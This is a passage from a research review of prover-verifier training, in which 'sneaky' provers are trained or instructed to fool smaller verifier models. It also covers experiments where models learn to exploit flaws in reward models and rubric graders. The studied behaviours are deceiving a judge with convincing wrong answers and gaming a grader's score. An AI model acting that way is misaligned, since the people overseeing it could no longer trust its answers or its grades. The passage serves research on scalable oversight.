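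### Attacks by separate sneaky provers

The step counts may have risen only because the two roles share weights, so that training the helpful role interferes with the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore froze verifiers from five rounds of training and attacked each with new provers that had no helpful role. They trained one of these provers with each of the three rewards and counted the steps it needed.

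The attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers resisted them better. With verifiers that had 1/100 of the prover's compute, no attack on a verifier from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps. Verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute remained exploitable until round 4, whether the attacker was rewarded for signed relative convincingness or for the score alone.

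These results depend on what counts as a successful attack. With either sneaky reward, 95% of the attacker's solutions had to be wrong, and the wrong ones had to score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. When the reward was the score alone, the attacker's accuracy had to fall below 20%. So an attack succeeds only if the verifier fails on most of the problems. An attacker that found highly convincing wrong solutions to one problem in ten, and unconvincing ones to the rest, could still count as a failure. For anyone who needs soundness, the share of problems with at least one convincing wrong solution would be more informative.

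The attackers also searched a fairly narrow range of text. They came from the same model family as the helpful prover and were trained with a small penalty for moving far from their starting point. Anil and colleagues had optimised messages directly with their small verifiers, but none of these attacks did. Direct optimisation is harder with text because words can't change by small amounts, but methods exist, and Kirchner and colleagues say a fuller evaluation would include them.

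They did run one test that searches many solutions to the same problem. They sampled up to 2,560 of the helpful prover's solutions to each test problem and drew n of them, half correct and half incorrect. Then they checked whether the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. A random choice would be right half the time. The test gets harder as n grows, because each additional wrong solution might be one the verifier scores far too high.

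Verifiers from later rounds did better at this when judging solutions by the prover from their own round. But the prover wrote the wrong solutions in its helpful role, in which training did not reward it for wrong solutions. The prover also changed between rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from its solutions becoming easier to judge.

### Training on the score alone

Developers commonly train a language model to raise the score it gets from a learned reward model, without separately checking whether its answers are right. Kirchner and colleagues included the reward based only on the verifier's score to see what repeated rounds of this training would do. In each round, they trained the prover until its average accuracy over the last 80 steps fell below 20%. This is over-optimisation, since the verifier's score keeps rising while the solutions get worse. The researchers then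 added equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from all stages of the run to the next verifier's training data.

The fall generally came later with each round. The verifiers also got better at picking a correct solution from a balanced set. Their resistance to attackers with the two sneaky rewards improved in some cases but not in others. A pilot with human judges found no significant gain in their accuracy.

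One likely reason for the mixed resistance is that a prover rewarded only for its score has no incentive to look for wrong solutions when right ones score just as well. Suppose the best correct solution to a problem scores 2 and the best incorrect one scores 1.9. The prover will settle on the correct solution, so the verifier will never train on the incorrect one, which a sneaky prover would have found and submitted.

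### Verifiers that are too small or too large

Kirchner and colleagues kept the prover the same and varied the verifier's size. When the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/63 of the prover's compute, training with the two roles went much as it had in the main run. Training failed at both extremes of verifier size.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Training with helpful and sneaky roles | Training on the score alone |
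|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable; the prover becomes weak and hard to read | Smaller gains in robustness |
| 1/1,000 | Robustness rises, but separate attackers succeed until round 4 | Smaller gains, with a setback in some rounds |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeds after round 0 within 8,000 steps | Among the largest gains |
| Equal | Robustness doesn't rise; the prover is accurate but hard to read | Smaller gains |

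At 1/10,000, the verifier may be too weak to check anything. One sample answers the question about Shawna's father with many sentences about introducing useful notation and naming conventions, then starts counting in dollars, gives 3 × 5 as 190, and concludes that he paid $385. If the verifier can't distinguish this from a solution, its score doesn't reward the prover for writing sensibly.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that when the verifier is as large as the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes because the two models are so similar. That would explain why these verifiers didn't become more robust, but it doesn't obviously explain why the helpful solutions became hard to read. A verifier of that size may often be able to work out the answer itself. It could then judge a solution by its final answer, and the prover would gain nothing by setting out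 clear steps.

Neither explanation has been tested directly, and Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. They tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the verifier at 1/1,000 and reused it for the others.

It is also unclear whether the ratio itself matters. The prover stayed the same, so a smaller ratio always meant a verifier that was worse at arithmetic. The failure at 1/10,000 may have occurred because the verifier lacked the minimum skill needed for grade-school problems, regardless of the prover's size. In that case, a verifier with 1/1,000,000 of a much stronger prover's compute could work only if it had that skill. An experiment would have to vary the prover's size as well to separate the effect of the ratio from that of the verifier's skill. Until then, the favourable range found here can't be used to predict how large a verifier needs to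 be for harder problems.

### When the two roles write differently

If the helpful and sneaky provers write in different styles, the verifier can use style to judge correctness, because the role that wrote a solution is a good clue to whether it is correct. Suppose 95% of helpful solutions are correct and 95% of sneaky ones are incorrect. If only the helpful prover numbers its steps, the verifier can be right 95% of the time by accepting solutions with numbered steps and rejecting the rest. This stops working when a new sneaky prover numbers its steps too.

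To measure how much the two roles' solutions differed, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model, called a discriminator, to guess which role had written a solution. They trained a new discriminator for the prover's state at every 400th step. They scored each one by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it rates a random helpful solution as more likely to be helpful than a random sneaky one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance.

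With signed relative convincingness, the value approached 1 by the end of the first round, so even this tiny model could distinguish the roles. The value stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With correctness-gated convincingness, the roles were easy to distinguish in every round.

The verifier also improved less reliably under the second reward. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5 onward. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the roles quickly settled into distinct styles, which gave the verifier an easy clue and little practice at judging correctness.

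The rewards in the table suggest how this could happen. With correctness-gated convincingness, the sneaky prover at first gains most by making its answers wrong in whatever way is easiest, and can improve its score later. With signed relative convincingness, an unconvincing solution earns −1 even if it fits the role. This gives both roles a reason to move towards the style that the verifier currently scores highly, and the difference between the roles matters mainly among solutions already in that style.

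The value near 0.5 in the last round has another possible cause. By then the sneaky prover needed many steps to stop giving correct answers, so for part of the round its solutions may have resembled the helpful ones because they were also correct. Comparing the two roles' solutions only where the sneaky answer was wrong would settle this. The discriminator was also very small, so it may have missed stylistic differences that a larger verifier could use.

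A more direct remedy would be to compare correct and incorrect solutions from the same role, so that the role's style would not reveal which was correct. But few such comparisons are available, because a well-trained helpful prover makes few mistakes and a well-trained sneaky prover gets few answers right. Training on the score alone avoids this problem because a single prover with no assigned role writes both the correct and the incorrect solutions.

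### One dataset and a tuned recipe

Kirchner and colleagues tuned the share of solutions from each earlier round to make the verifier more robust over time. They did this at 1/1,000 with signed relative convincingness, the setting of the main run, so some of the improvement in that run reflects the tuning. The results at 1/100 are better evidence in this respect, because nobody tuned the shares for that size.

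The grade-school problems are easy, and their solutions follow a standard pattern. The prover's initial training also included some problems from the GSM training set, though repeating the experiment with models that had no special training in mathematics gave similar results. A longer argument would offer more places to hide a flaw, and a verifier might need abilities that these problems don't require.

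For problems without known answers, Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier might learn from other signals, such as whether several solutions agree or how convincing they are. Both signals seem risky with a sneaky prover. It is trained to be convincing, and if it makes the same mistake in every solution, its solutions will agree.

Finally, the verifier could only read what it received. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that Kirchner and colleagues trained their models using only the single-message protocol of Anil and colleagues. Kirchner and colleagues propose games with several turns, including one in which the prover repeatedly tries to reverse the verifier's judgment of the same claim.

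### A partial replication with open models

Kim and Lee repeated the training with Llama-2-7B as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, using 8,000 problems for each. To speed up training, which had been too slow, they told the sneaky prover the correct answer, so that it could avoid that answer without first solving the problem, and scaled the verifier's scores to a standard spread within each group. They also trained the verifier with cross-entropy and the prover with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm.

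As in the original study, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after some number of steps, and deception eventually became difficult. In round 4, the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data, and Kim and Lee stopped there.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the verifier had become sound. The prover may have been weak, since it solved only 9.6% of the test problems before training. The verifier has fewer parameters but belongs to a newer model family, so it may not have been worse at math than the prover. The replication also didn't include attacks by separate sneaky provers, which were the original study's best evidence of robustness.

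In Kim and Lee's main proposal, a translator rewrites the solutions of another model, the solver. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and defend a wrong answer in its sneaky role. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. A preliminary trial with a verifier of only 0.5 billion parameters showed little improvement in legibility.

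When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to defend a wrong answer too. Kim and Lee try to discourage it from doing so convincingly. In this case, the translator earns −v′ if the rewritten solution's scaled score v′ is above the group average, and −2 otherwise.

However, the translator writes only four solutions per group, so no scaled score can exceed about 1.73. The penalty for a convincing defence of a wrong answer is therefore always smaller than the penalty for an unconvincing one. The translator earns the most reward with a score just above average, so the reward limits how convincing it becomes but never favours a solution that the verifier would rank low.

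### Deceiving a judge one step at a time

A verifier that scores a whole solution doesn't show where the mistake is. A process reward model scores each step, but training one usually requires people to label the steps. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) instead trains one on wrong steps produced by a sneaky prover. The prover takes a correct step from a competition mathematics solution and rewrites it. It gets a reward of 1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model gets 1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one.

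Training alternates between the generator and the judge, with five updates each. Half of the steps the judge trains on are originals, and half are wrong steps from current and past generators, which keeps it from forgetting how to detect earlier kinds of errors. A program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the original. A step that reaches the same result by an unusual route could therefore be mislabeled.

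The style problem could arise here too, because all the correct steps come from the dataset and all the wrong ones from a language model. The judge could learn to recognise the model's writing. The generator has some incentive to imitate the original style, but only a test like the discriminator would show whether it does.

Juneja and colleagues evaluated the judge by using it to guide other models as they solved problems, choosing each step from up to five candidates. They report an average improvement of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the best earlier process reward model. The averages behind this figure are hard to trust because, for one of the guided models, Gemma-3-27B, they differ by 12.6 points even though the lead on any single benchmark is at most 6.4. If the five mathematics benchmarks are weighted equally, each of the four guided models gains between 1.8 and 2.9 points over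 ReST-MCTS.

So the adversarial examples seem to make the judge somewhat more useful, including on exams it did not train on. These benchmarks don't establish that the judge is sound, however, because the candidates it ranks come from models trying to solve the problem. A new generator could still fool a judge that is good at spotting those models' mistakes.

Juneja and colleagues started both players from the same 8-billion-parameter model, whereas Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because judging a single altered step is easier than judging a whole solution, and the two studies measured different outcomes.

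Juneja and colleagues also argue that training converges to a Nash equilibrium if penalties keep both models close to their starting points. They assume that convergence follows when each player's payoff is strongly concave in its own strategy, which isn't true in general. For example, if one player picks x to raise 2xy − x²/2 and the other picks y to raise 2xy − y²/2, both payoffs meet the condition, but an increase by either player prompts a larger one by the other, so small values grow instead of settling. They acknowledge that they can't claim to find the equilibrium with real networks. Even a Nash equilibrium could leave the verifier unsound, as the theory of prover-verifier games shows.

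### Deception by instruction only

Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models on GPQA Diamond, a harder set of 198 graduate-level science questions, but did not train either side. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told about the deception, questioned it for up to 12 rounds.

Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of the 198 runs, or 6.1%. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18, or 9.1%. A difference of six runs could easily be due to chance.

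Those rates look low for a verifier with no adversarial training, but a prover that only follows instructions is a much weaker opponent than one trained against the verifier. The sneaky prover in checkability training spent thousands of steps learning which errors one verifier would miss. Sonnet had no such training. Zhang and colleagues say that their rates cover only these two strategies and don't estimate how often an adaptive prover would succeed. A comparable test would train Sonnet, or an open model of similar strength, on Haiku's verdicts and then count the wrong answers that Haiku accepts on new questions.

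## The accuracy cost of checkable answers

Checkability training made the verifier harder to fool but left the helpful prover less accurate than it could have been. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses by being trained to be checkable as well as correct. Kirchner and colleagues cite Leike (2022), *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, for the idea of such a tax. Leike uses "performance tax" for any loss of capability that comes from aligning a model, or making it behave as people intend.

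### The gap in the 2024 experiment

Kirchner and colleagues compared the helpful prover with a model they trained without a verifier and rewarded only for correct final answers. Kim and Lee put this model's accuracy at 80% and the helpful prover's at 60%. Both figures are approximate because Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracies in charts.

According to OpenAI's summary, checkability training improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. This is roughly consistent with accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively, if the starting model scored about 40%. The model trained for checkability would then be about 20 percentage points less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone.

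The more accurate model's solutions grew longer as it learned to solve each question in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Human judges found the solutions harder to assess. At about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions were reaching the maximum length.

The size of the tax depends partly on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose a stopping point. It would be better to compare the helpful prover's accuracy with that of the correctness-only model at the stage when their solutions were equally legible. The main human trial used solutions from the end of each round, when the helpful prover's accuracy had usually dipped.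 If the 60% comes from the same point, it understates the prover's best accuracy.

Leike prefers to measure a performance tax by the extra computation a model needs when answering to regain its lost performance. If the model has to write two solutions and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. A helpful prover with a 60% chance of solving each problem would produce at least one correct solution in two attempts 84% of the time, and the verifier could try to pick it out. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because errors cluster on hard problems. Kirchner and colleagues found that for about a third of the test problems, 128 attempts were either all correct or all incorrect.

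### One text with two jobs

The helpful prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text, and these two tasks can conflict. For example, solving a problem in two ways helps catch mistakes, but it gives the reader twice as much to check.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that training the prover to reason legibly may have limited its accuracy, so they may have overestimated how much accuracy is lost by making answers checkable. They suggest letting one model reason in whatever way works best and training a second to turn that reasoning into a readable justification. They also think this would be safer, because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks might teach it to hide its intentions.

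Kim and Lee built a system of this kind in February 2026. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the earlier definition of completeness, which also required the prover to solve every problem. Dropping that requirement lets a second model learn to write checkable solutions without having to find the answers, though it does not make any model more accurate.

### A solver and a translator

In the decoupled prover-verifier game, a solver finds the answer and a translator writes the solution that the verifier reads. Kim and Lee train them in this order:

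1. **Solver.** Llama-2-7B learns by reinforcement to solve grade-school problems, earning 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. After eight passes through its training problems, its weights stay fixed.
2. **Solutions to translate.** The solver writes 16 solutions to each of 16,000 problems. Half of the problems are for training the translator and half for training the verifier.
3. **First verifier.** Qwen2-1.5B learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using the output of a translator that has had no special training.
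4. **Translator.** A fresh copy of Llama-2-7B learns two roles. The faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution and must keep its final answer. The sneaky translator also receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.
5. **New verifier.** A fresh copy of Qwen2-1.5B trains on translations from every round so far. Each round has twice the weight of the one before, so the newest always supplies slightly more than half.

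Kim and Lee ran eight rounds of the last two steps. They adapted the translator's reward from signed relative convincingness, the reward that worked best for Kirchner and colleagues.

The verifier sees the problem and the translation but not the solver's original solution, so that solution can be as long and untidy as the solver needs. A translation counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. The translator is also instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, but the training reward doesn't depend on whether it does, so the translation gives no assurance about how the solver reached its answer. If the solver guesses correctly, the translator can earn full reward by inventing a good argument. That is acceptable for checking whether an answer is right, which Kirchner and colleagues distinguish from explaining how a model arrived at it.

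### When the solver is wrong

Kim and Lee's theorem concerns the game in which the verifier commits to its rule first. A verifier, a faithful translator and a sneaky translator are in equilibrium if and only if two conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always gives the same answer as the solver.
- The verifier accepts the faithful translator's solution whenever it is correct, and rejects every incorrect solution from any source.

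The proof resembles the one for ordinary prover-verifier games, including its assumption that a verifier with zero loss is available. The new proof must also handle the solver's mistakes, because the faithful translator then has to argue for a wrong answer, as the sneaky one does.

In the library problem, for example, Llama-2-7B left out yesterday's 42 books and answered 126 before it was trained as a solver. Suppose the translator's reward is 1 plus the verifier's score if it keeps the solver's answer, and 0 if it changes it. A sound verifier gives any argument for 126 a score of 0, so the translator gets a reward of 1 for keeping the mistake. If it corrected the answer to 168, the verifier might give it a full score of 1, but the translator's reward would be 0. The translator therefore gets the most reward by keeping the wrong answer, which the verifier then rejects.

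At equilibrium, the user gets the solver's accuracy and also learns which answers are wrong. If the solver is right on 57% of problems, the verifier would accept exactly those answers and reject the other 43%. The system could then have the solver retry the rejected problems. However, the translator can't fix mistakes itself. People often notice a missing step when they write out a solution carefully, but the translator would lose reward for adding one.

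The untrained solver made the same mistake that the sneaky translator used after eight rounds. This is only one example, but it suggests that training against a sneaky translator could also help a verifier catch honest mistakes.

### Results on school arithmetic

Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged collection of grade-school word problems.

| System | Accuracy |
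|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver after training for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after faithful translation | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing about two answers. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points, or one problem, so the legibility tax has almost disappeared on this measure.

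However, the design makes this result easy to achieve. The translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer. A translator that copied the solver's solution verbatim would score 57.0% with perfect faithfulness, without making anything easier to check. The figures show that translation doesn't spoil the answers, but the tradeoff might reappear elsewhere.

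The accuracy cost could reappear in the verifier's decisions. If the verifier accepted only 70% of the correct translations, the user would have an accepted, correct answer to about 40% of the problems, even though the translator's accuracy was still 56.9%. Kim and Lee plot the verifier's average scores during the first two rounds but don't report how many correct translations it accepts or how many wrong ones it rejects. They also didn't attack the final verifier with new sneaky translators, so its soundness after eight rounds is unknown.

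### A weak baseline

The comparison with the ordinary game is also less favourable to the new method than it looks, because the ordinary prover did worse than in the original study. It scored 34.7 points below the solver, rather than 20, and achieved only 27% of the solver's improvement over the untrained model, whereas OpenAI reported half.

One likely reason is that the ordinary prover had no room to work out the answer before writing its proof. The translator always had the solver's solution, which could run to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference may be another main cause of the tax. The experiment therefore changed two things at once, using separate models for solving and proving and giving the system room to reason out of the verifier's sight. If an ordinary prover with a private scratchpad also reached about 57%, a separate translator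 would be unnecessary.

The training schedules also differed. The solver trained on correctness alone, whereas the ordinary prover started each round from the untrained model and divided its training between two roles. The prover's accuracy also changed during each round, and Kim and Lee don't say which stage of training the 22.3% comes from. Starting the ordinary prover from the trained solver would be a simple way to measure how much of the gap comes from relearning arithmetic each round.

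These were also small models, released in 2023 and 2024, working on problems with short, standard solutions. Translation may be harder when the solver is much stronger. For school arithmetic, any correct answer has a short justification. On a research problem, a solver might reach the right answer from patterns that it can't turn into a proof, and the translator would have to find an argument that the solver never had.

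### Short solutions and skipped steps

Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. Their evidence for better legibility is that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. The round 8 library solution omits an addition that the wordier round 0 version included. The translator already knew the answer, so it could state the total without deriving it.

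Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) present results in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* suggesting that length is a poor guide to how useful a text is to a weaker reader. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They showed two small models increasingly long opening portions of correct traces and recorded how often the small models then reached the correct answer. They call the average success rate first-order transfer utility.

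Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces but ranked seventh for transfer utility. Magistral-Small tied for the second-shortest traces and ranked last. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first, even though its traces were among the longest and most repetitive. Transfer utility also helped predict whether weak models could verify traces in mathematics and logic, but was less useful for traces that relied on facts.

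A similar test for the translations would remove the final answer from each and check whether a small model can still work it out. On the round 8 library solution, the model would have to do the missing addition itself, as a verifier must to tell 168 from 126.

Roytburg and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of 12 in transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and the rank correlation between the 12 models' overall accuracy and transfer utility is only about −0.17. These results are weak evidence for a legibility tax in newer models. The models also differ in many ways besides accuracy. Measuring a tax requires training the same model with and without a reward for checkability.

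### Paying in computation instead

Even if translation preserves accuracy, the system has to write a second text for every problem, and by Leike's measure that extra computation is also a tax. The tax could approach 100% for school arithmetic, where the solution and the translation may be about equally long. It would be smaller for models that reason at length. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B wrote traces averaging roughly 3,800 to 4,800 tokens. A 400-token proof would add about a tenth to the text generated, plus the computation needed to read the trace.

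Leike thinks that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. He suggests that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could sometimes be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't compete for customers.

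## Judges that were never trained against a deceiver

A developer who doesn't want to accept the trade-offs of checkability can train a model against an ordinary judge, which was trained on typical answers but not on answers from a prover rewarded for fooling it. The model can learn to deceive the judge without being told to. It writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

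Suppose the model can't solve a problem and writes eight wrong solutions. The judge catches the error in seven and misses it in the eighth. Only the eighth gets a reward, so the model learns to write more solutions like it, as it would if that solution were correct. Over many problems, the model can get better at solving those within its reach and, on the rest, better at making errors the judge overlooks.

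### How quality falls while the score rises

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked how the large one scored the language model's answers.

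They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model's weights change. With both methods, true quality rose at first and then fell while the small model's score went on rising. These formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gain in true quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in true quality = d(α − β log d)

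Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The coefficient α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later falls. For best-of-n, d² equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking from 10 answers gains 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Beyond the peak, a longer search finds the reward model's mistakes faster than it finds better answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

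Simple random error in the score can't explain the fall. Suppose the errors are independent of quality, follow a normal distribution and vary as much as quality does. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. The score overstates how good the answer is, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall, the score must be wrong in some other way, for example by overrating unusual answers that only a long search finds.

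Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. Increasing the size of the model being optimised from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters left the gap between score and quality almost unchanged. This offers some reassurance that stronger provers may not widen the gap, but the evidence covers only two sizes of an old model family.

As a remedy, collecting more comparisons has quickly diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a limit on how much quality any method can gain from M comparisons, in a simplified model where the answers' qualities are unrelated. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the most any method can do is find the best of those 2M. If quality is normally distributed, that answer is on average at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations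 above the mean. The limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people in their experiments, and the best achievable quality did grow roughly with the square root of log M. They did not test human preferences or reinforcement learning. Their proof also assumes that nobody uses information about quality to choose which answers to compare. Adversarial training breaks this assumption because it looks for answers that the current judge gets wrong. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

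### Language models as graders

For open-ended tasks such as health advice, developers can use a language model to grade answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave such graders known flaws to see when training would exploit them. They added a bonus to the score of any answer with a particular irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and measured quality by the score without the bonus.

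In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The timing suggests how the models found the flaws. In three settings, the irrelevant feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones during the first 60 training steps, and the models began exploiting it by step 116. In the other three, the feature was rarer in good answers than in bad ones, and the models began exploiting it only after step 300. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that did not help it succeed. Six settings are too few to establish this, and a fixed bonus is cruder than a real grader's flaws.

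A grader's ordinary accuracy does not reliably predict whether a model will exploit it during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared two related graders on hard problems. The model exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the other in only one. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the model seldom earned a reward by answering correctly. However, Lyu and colleagues had first taught the model some bad answers that graders tend to accept. Without this preparation, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps.

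One defence is to look for weaknesses before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a procedure that alternates between writing poor answers that satisfy a rubric and revising the rubric to catch them. Models trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 settings. The procedure uses a deceiver, but only to improve the written criteria, and the grader's weights don't change. Another language model has to confirm each defect, so that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

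### Checking the judge's criticisms

A developer can also require the judge to justify its verdicts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, which may have no final number to compare with a known answer. Its verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score. A complete proof gets 1, one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward in training was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

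With this reward, the verifier could learn to give the right score for invented reasons. If the expert gave a proof 0, the verifier earned full reward for also giving 0, even if the flaw it described didn't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's criticisms and used the grades to train a second judge, the meta-verifier. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that a correct score backed by an invented criticism would earn little.

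The average grade of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned the grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising them, so part of the gain could be over-optimisation. New grades from the experts would be better evidence.

Checking a criticism is easier than finding a flaw, because the criticism points to a place in the proof. Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier examines a proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews the criticisms. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the harshest verdicts, the proof gets their score. If it confirms no criticism, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases are sent to experts or discarded.

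This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if the verifier misses a flaw every time, proofs with that flaw enter the next verifier's training data labelled as correct, which trains the next verifier to miss it too.

The proof-writing model, or generator, trains on the verifier's score and has no sneaky role. It also assesses its own proof, which determines 24% of its reward. If the verifier gives the proof 0, the generator can earn up to 0.24 by admitting the flaw and nothing by claiming that the proof is perfect. A correct proof that it rightly calls perfect earns 1. The generator therefore earns more by admitting an error than by hiding it, as long as the verifier can find the error. A flawed proof that the verifier accepts as correct can also earn 1.

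For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs and used the criticisms to revise the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. They judged the solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad complete. They also awarded 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90.

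These grades are good evidence that a learned judge can guide a long search without misleading it, at least when the generator isn't rewarded for being wrong. A comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is less convincing, because Shao and colleagues scored it with their own verifier and only their model had trained against that verifier.

### A prover with instructions to deceive

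In the deception tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 (95% Wilson interval 3.5% to 10.3%) when Sonnet had simple instructions, and 18 of 198 (5.8% to 13.9%) when the instructions were more strategic. The intervals account for chance variation between runs but not for better strategies, which could succeed much more often.

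Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often than it accepted wrong answers in the deception tests. When Sonnet gave its own answers to the same questions, 47 of its first answers were wrong, and Haiku accepted seven of them unchanged (14.9%, interval 7.4% to 27.7%). Sonnet's own mistakes were presumably on harder questions, where Haiku would struggle too, whereas the deception tests also included questions that Haiku could have answered alone. The 6.1% from the deception tests is therefore an average over easy and hard questions, and the rate may be higher on the questions where people most need help.

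Haiku's caution also had a cost. It accepted only 101 of Sonnet's 151 correct first answers unchanged, so completeness was about 67%.

### Verifiers near the limit of their competence

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, used the same kind of exchange with honest provers to test whether a verifier's acceptance is a good sign that an answer is correct. The prover supports its answer with three to five claims. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, and an answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changes it. The table compares accepted answers with the rest on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert-level questions.

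| Prover and verifier | Questions | Accepted answers that were correct | Other answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 15.2% | 22.3% |

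The figures for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA are uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues later reported 93.5% accuracy for the accepted answers. In both papers, Haiku's acceptance was informative on those questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of the correct ones, so its acceptance was not a sign that an answer was correct. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. The interval for the 7.1-point gap in the last row just includes zero, so Haiku's acceptance may have been uninformative rather than misleading.

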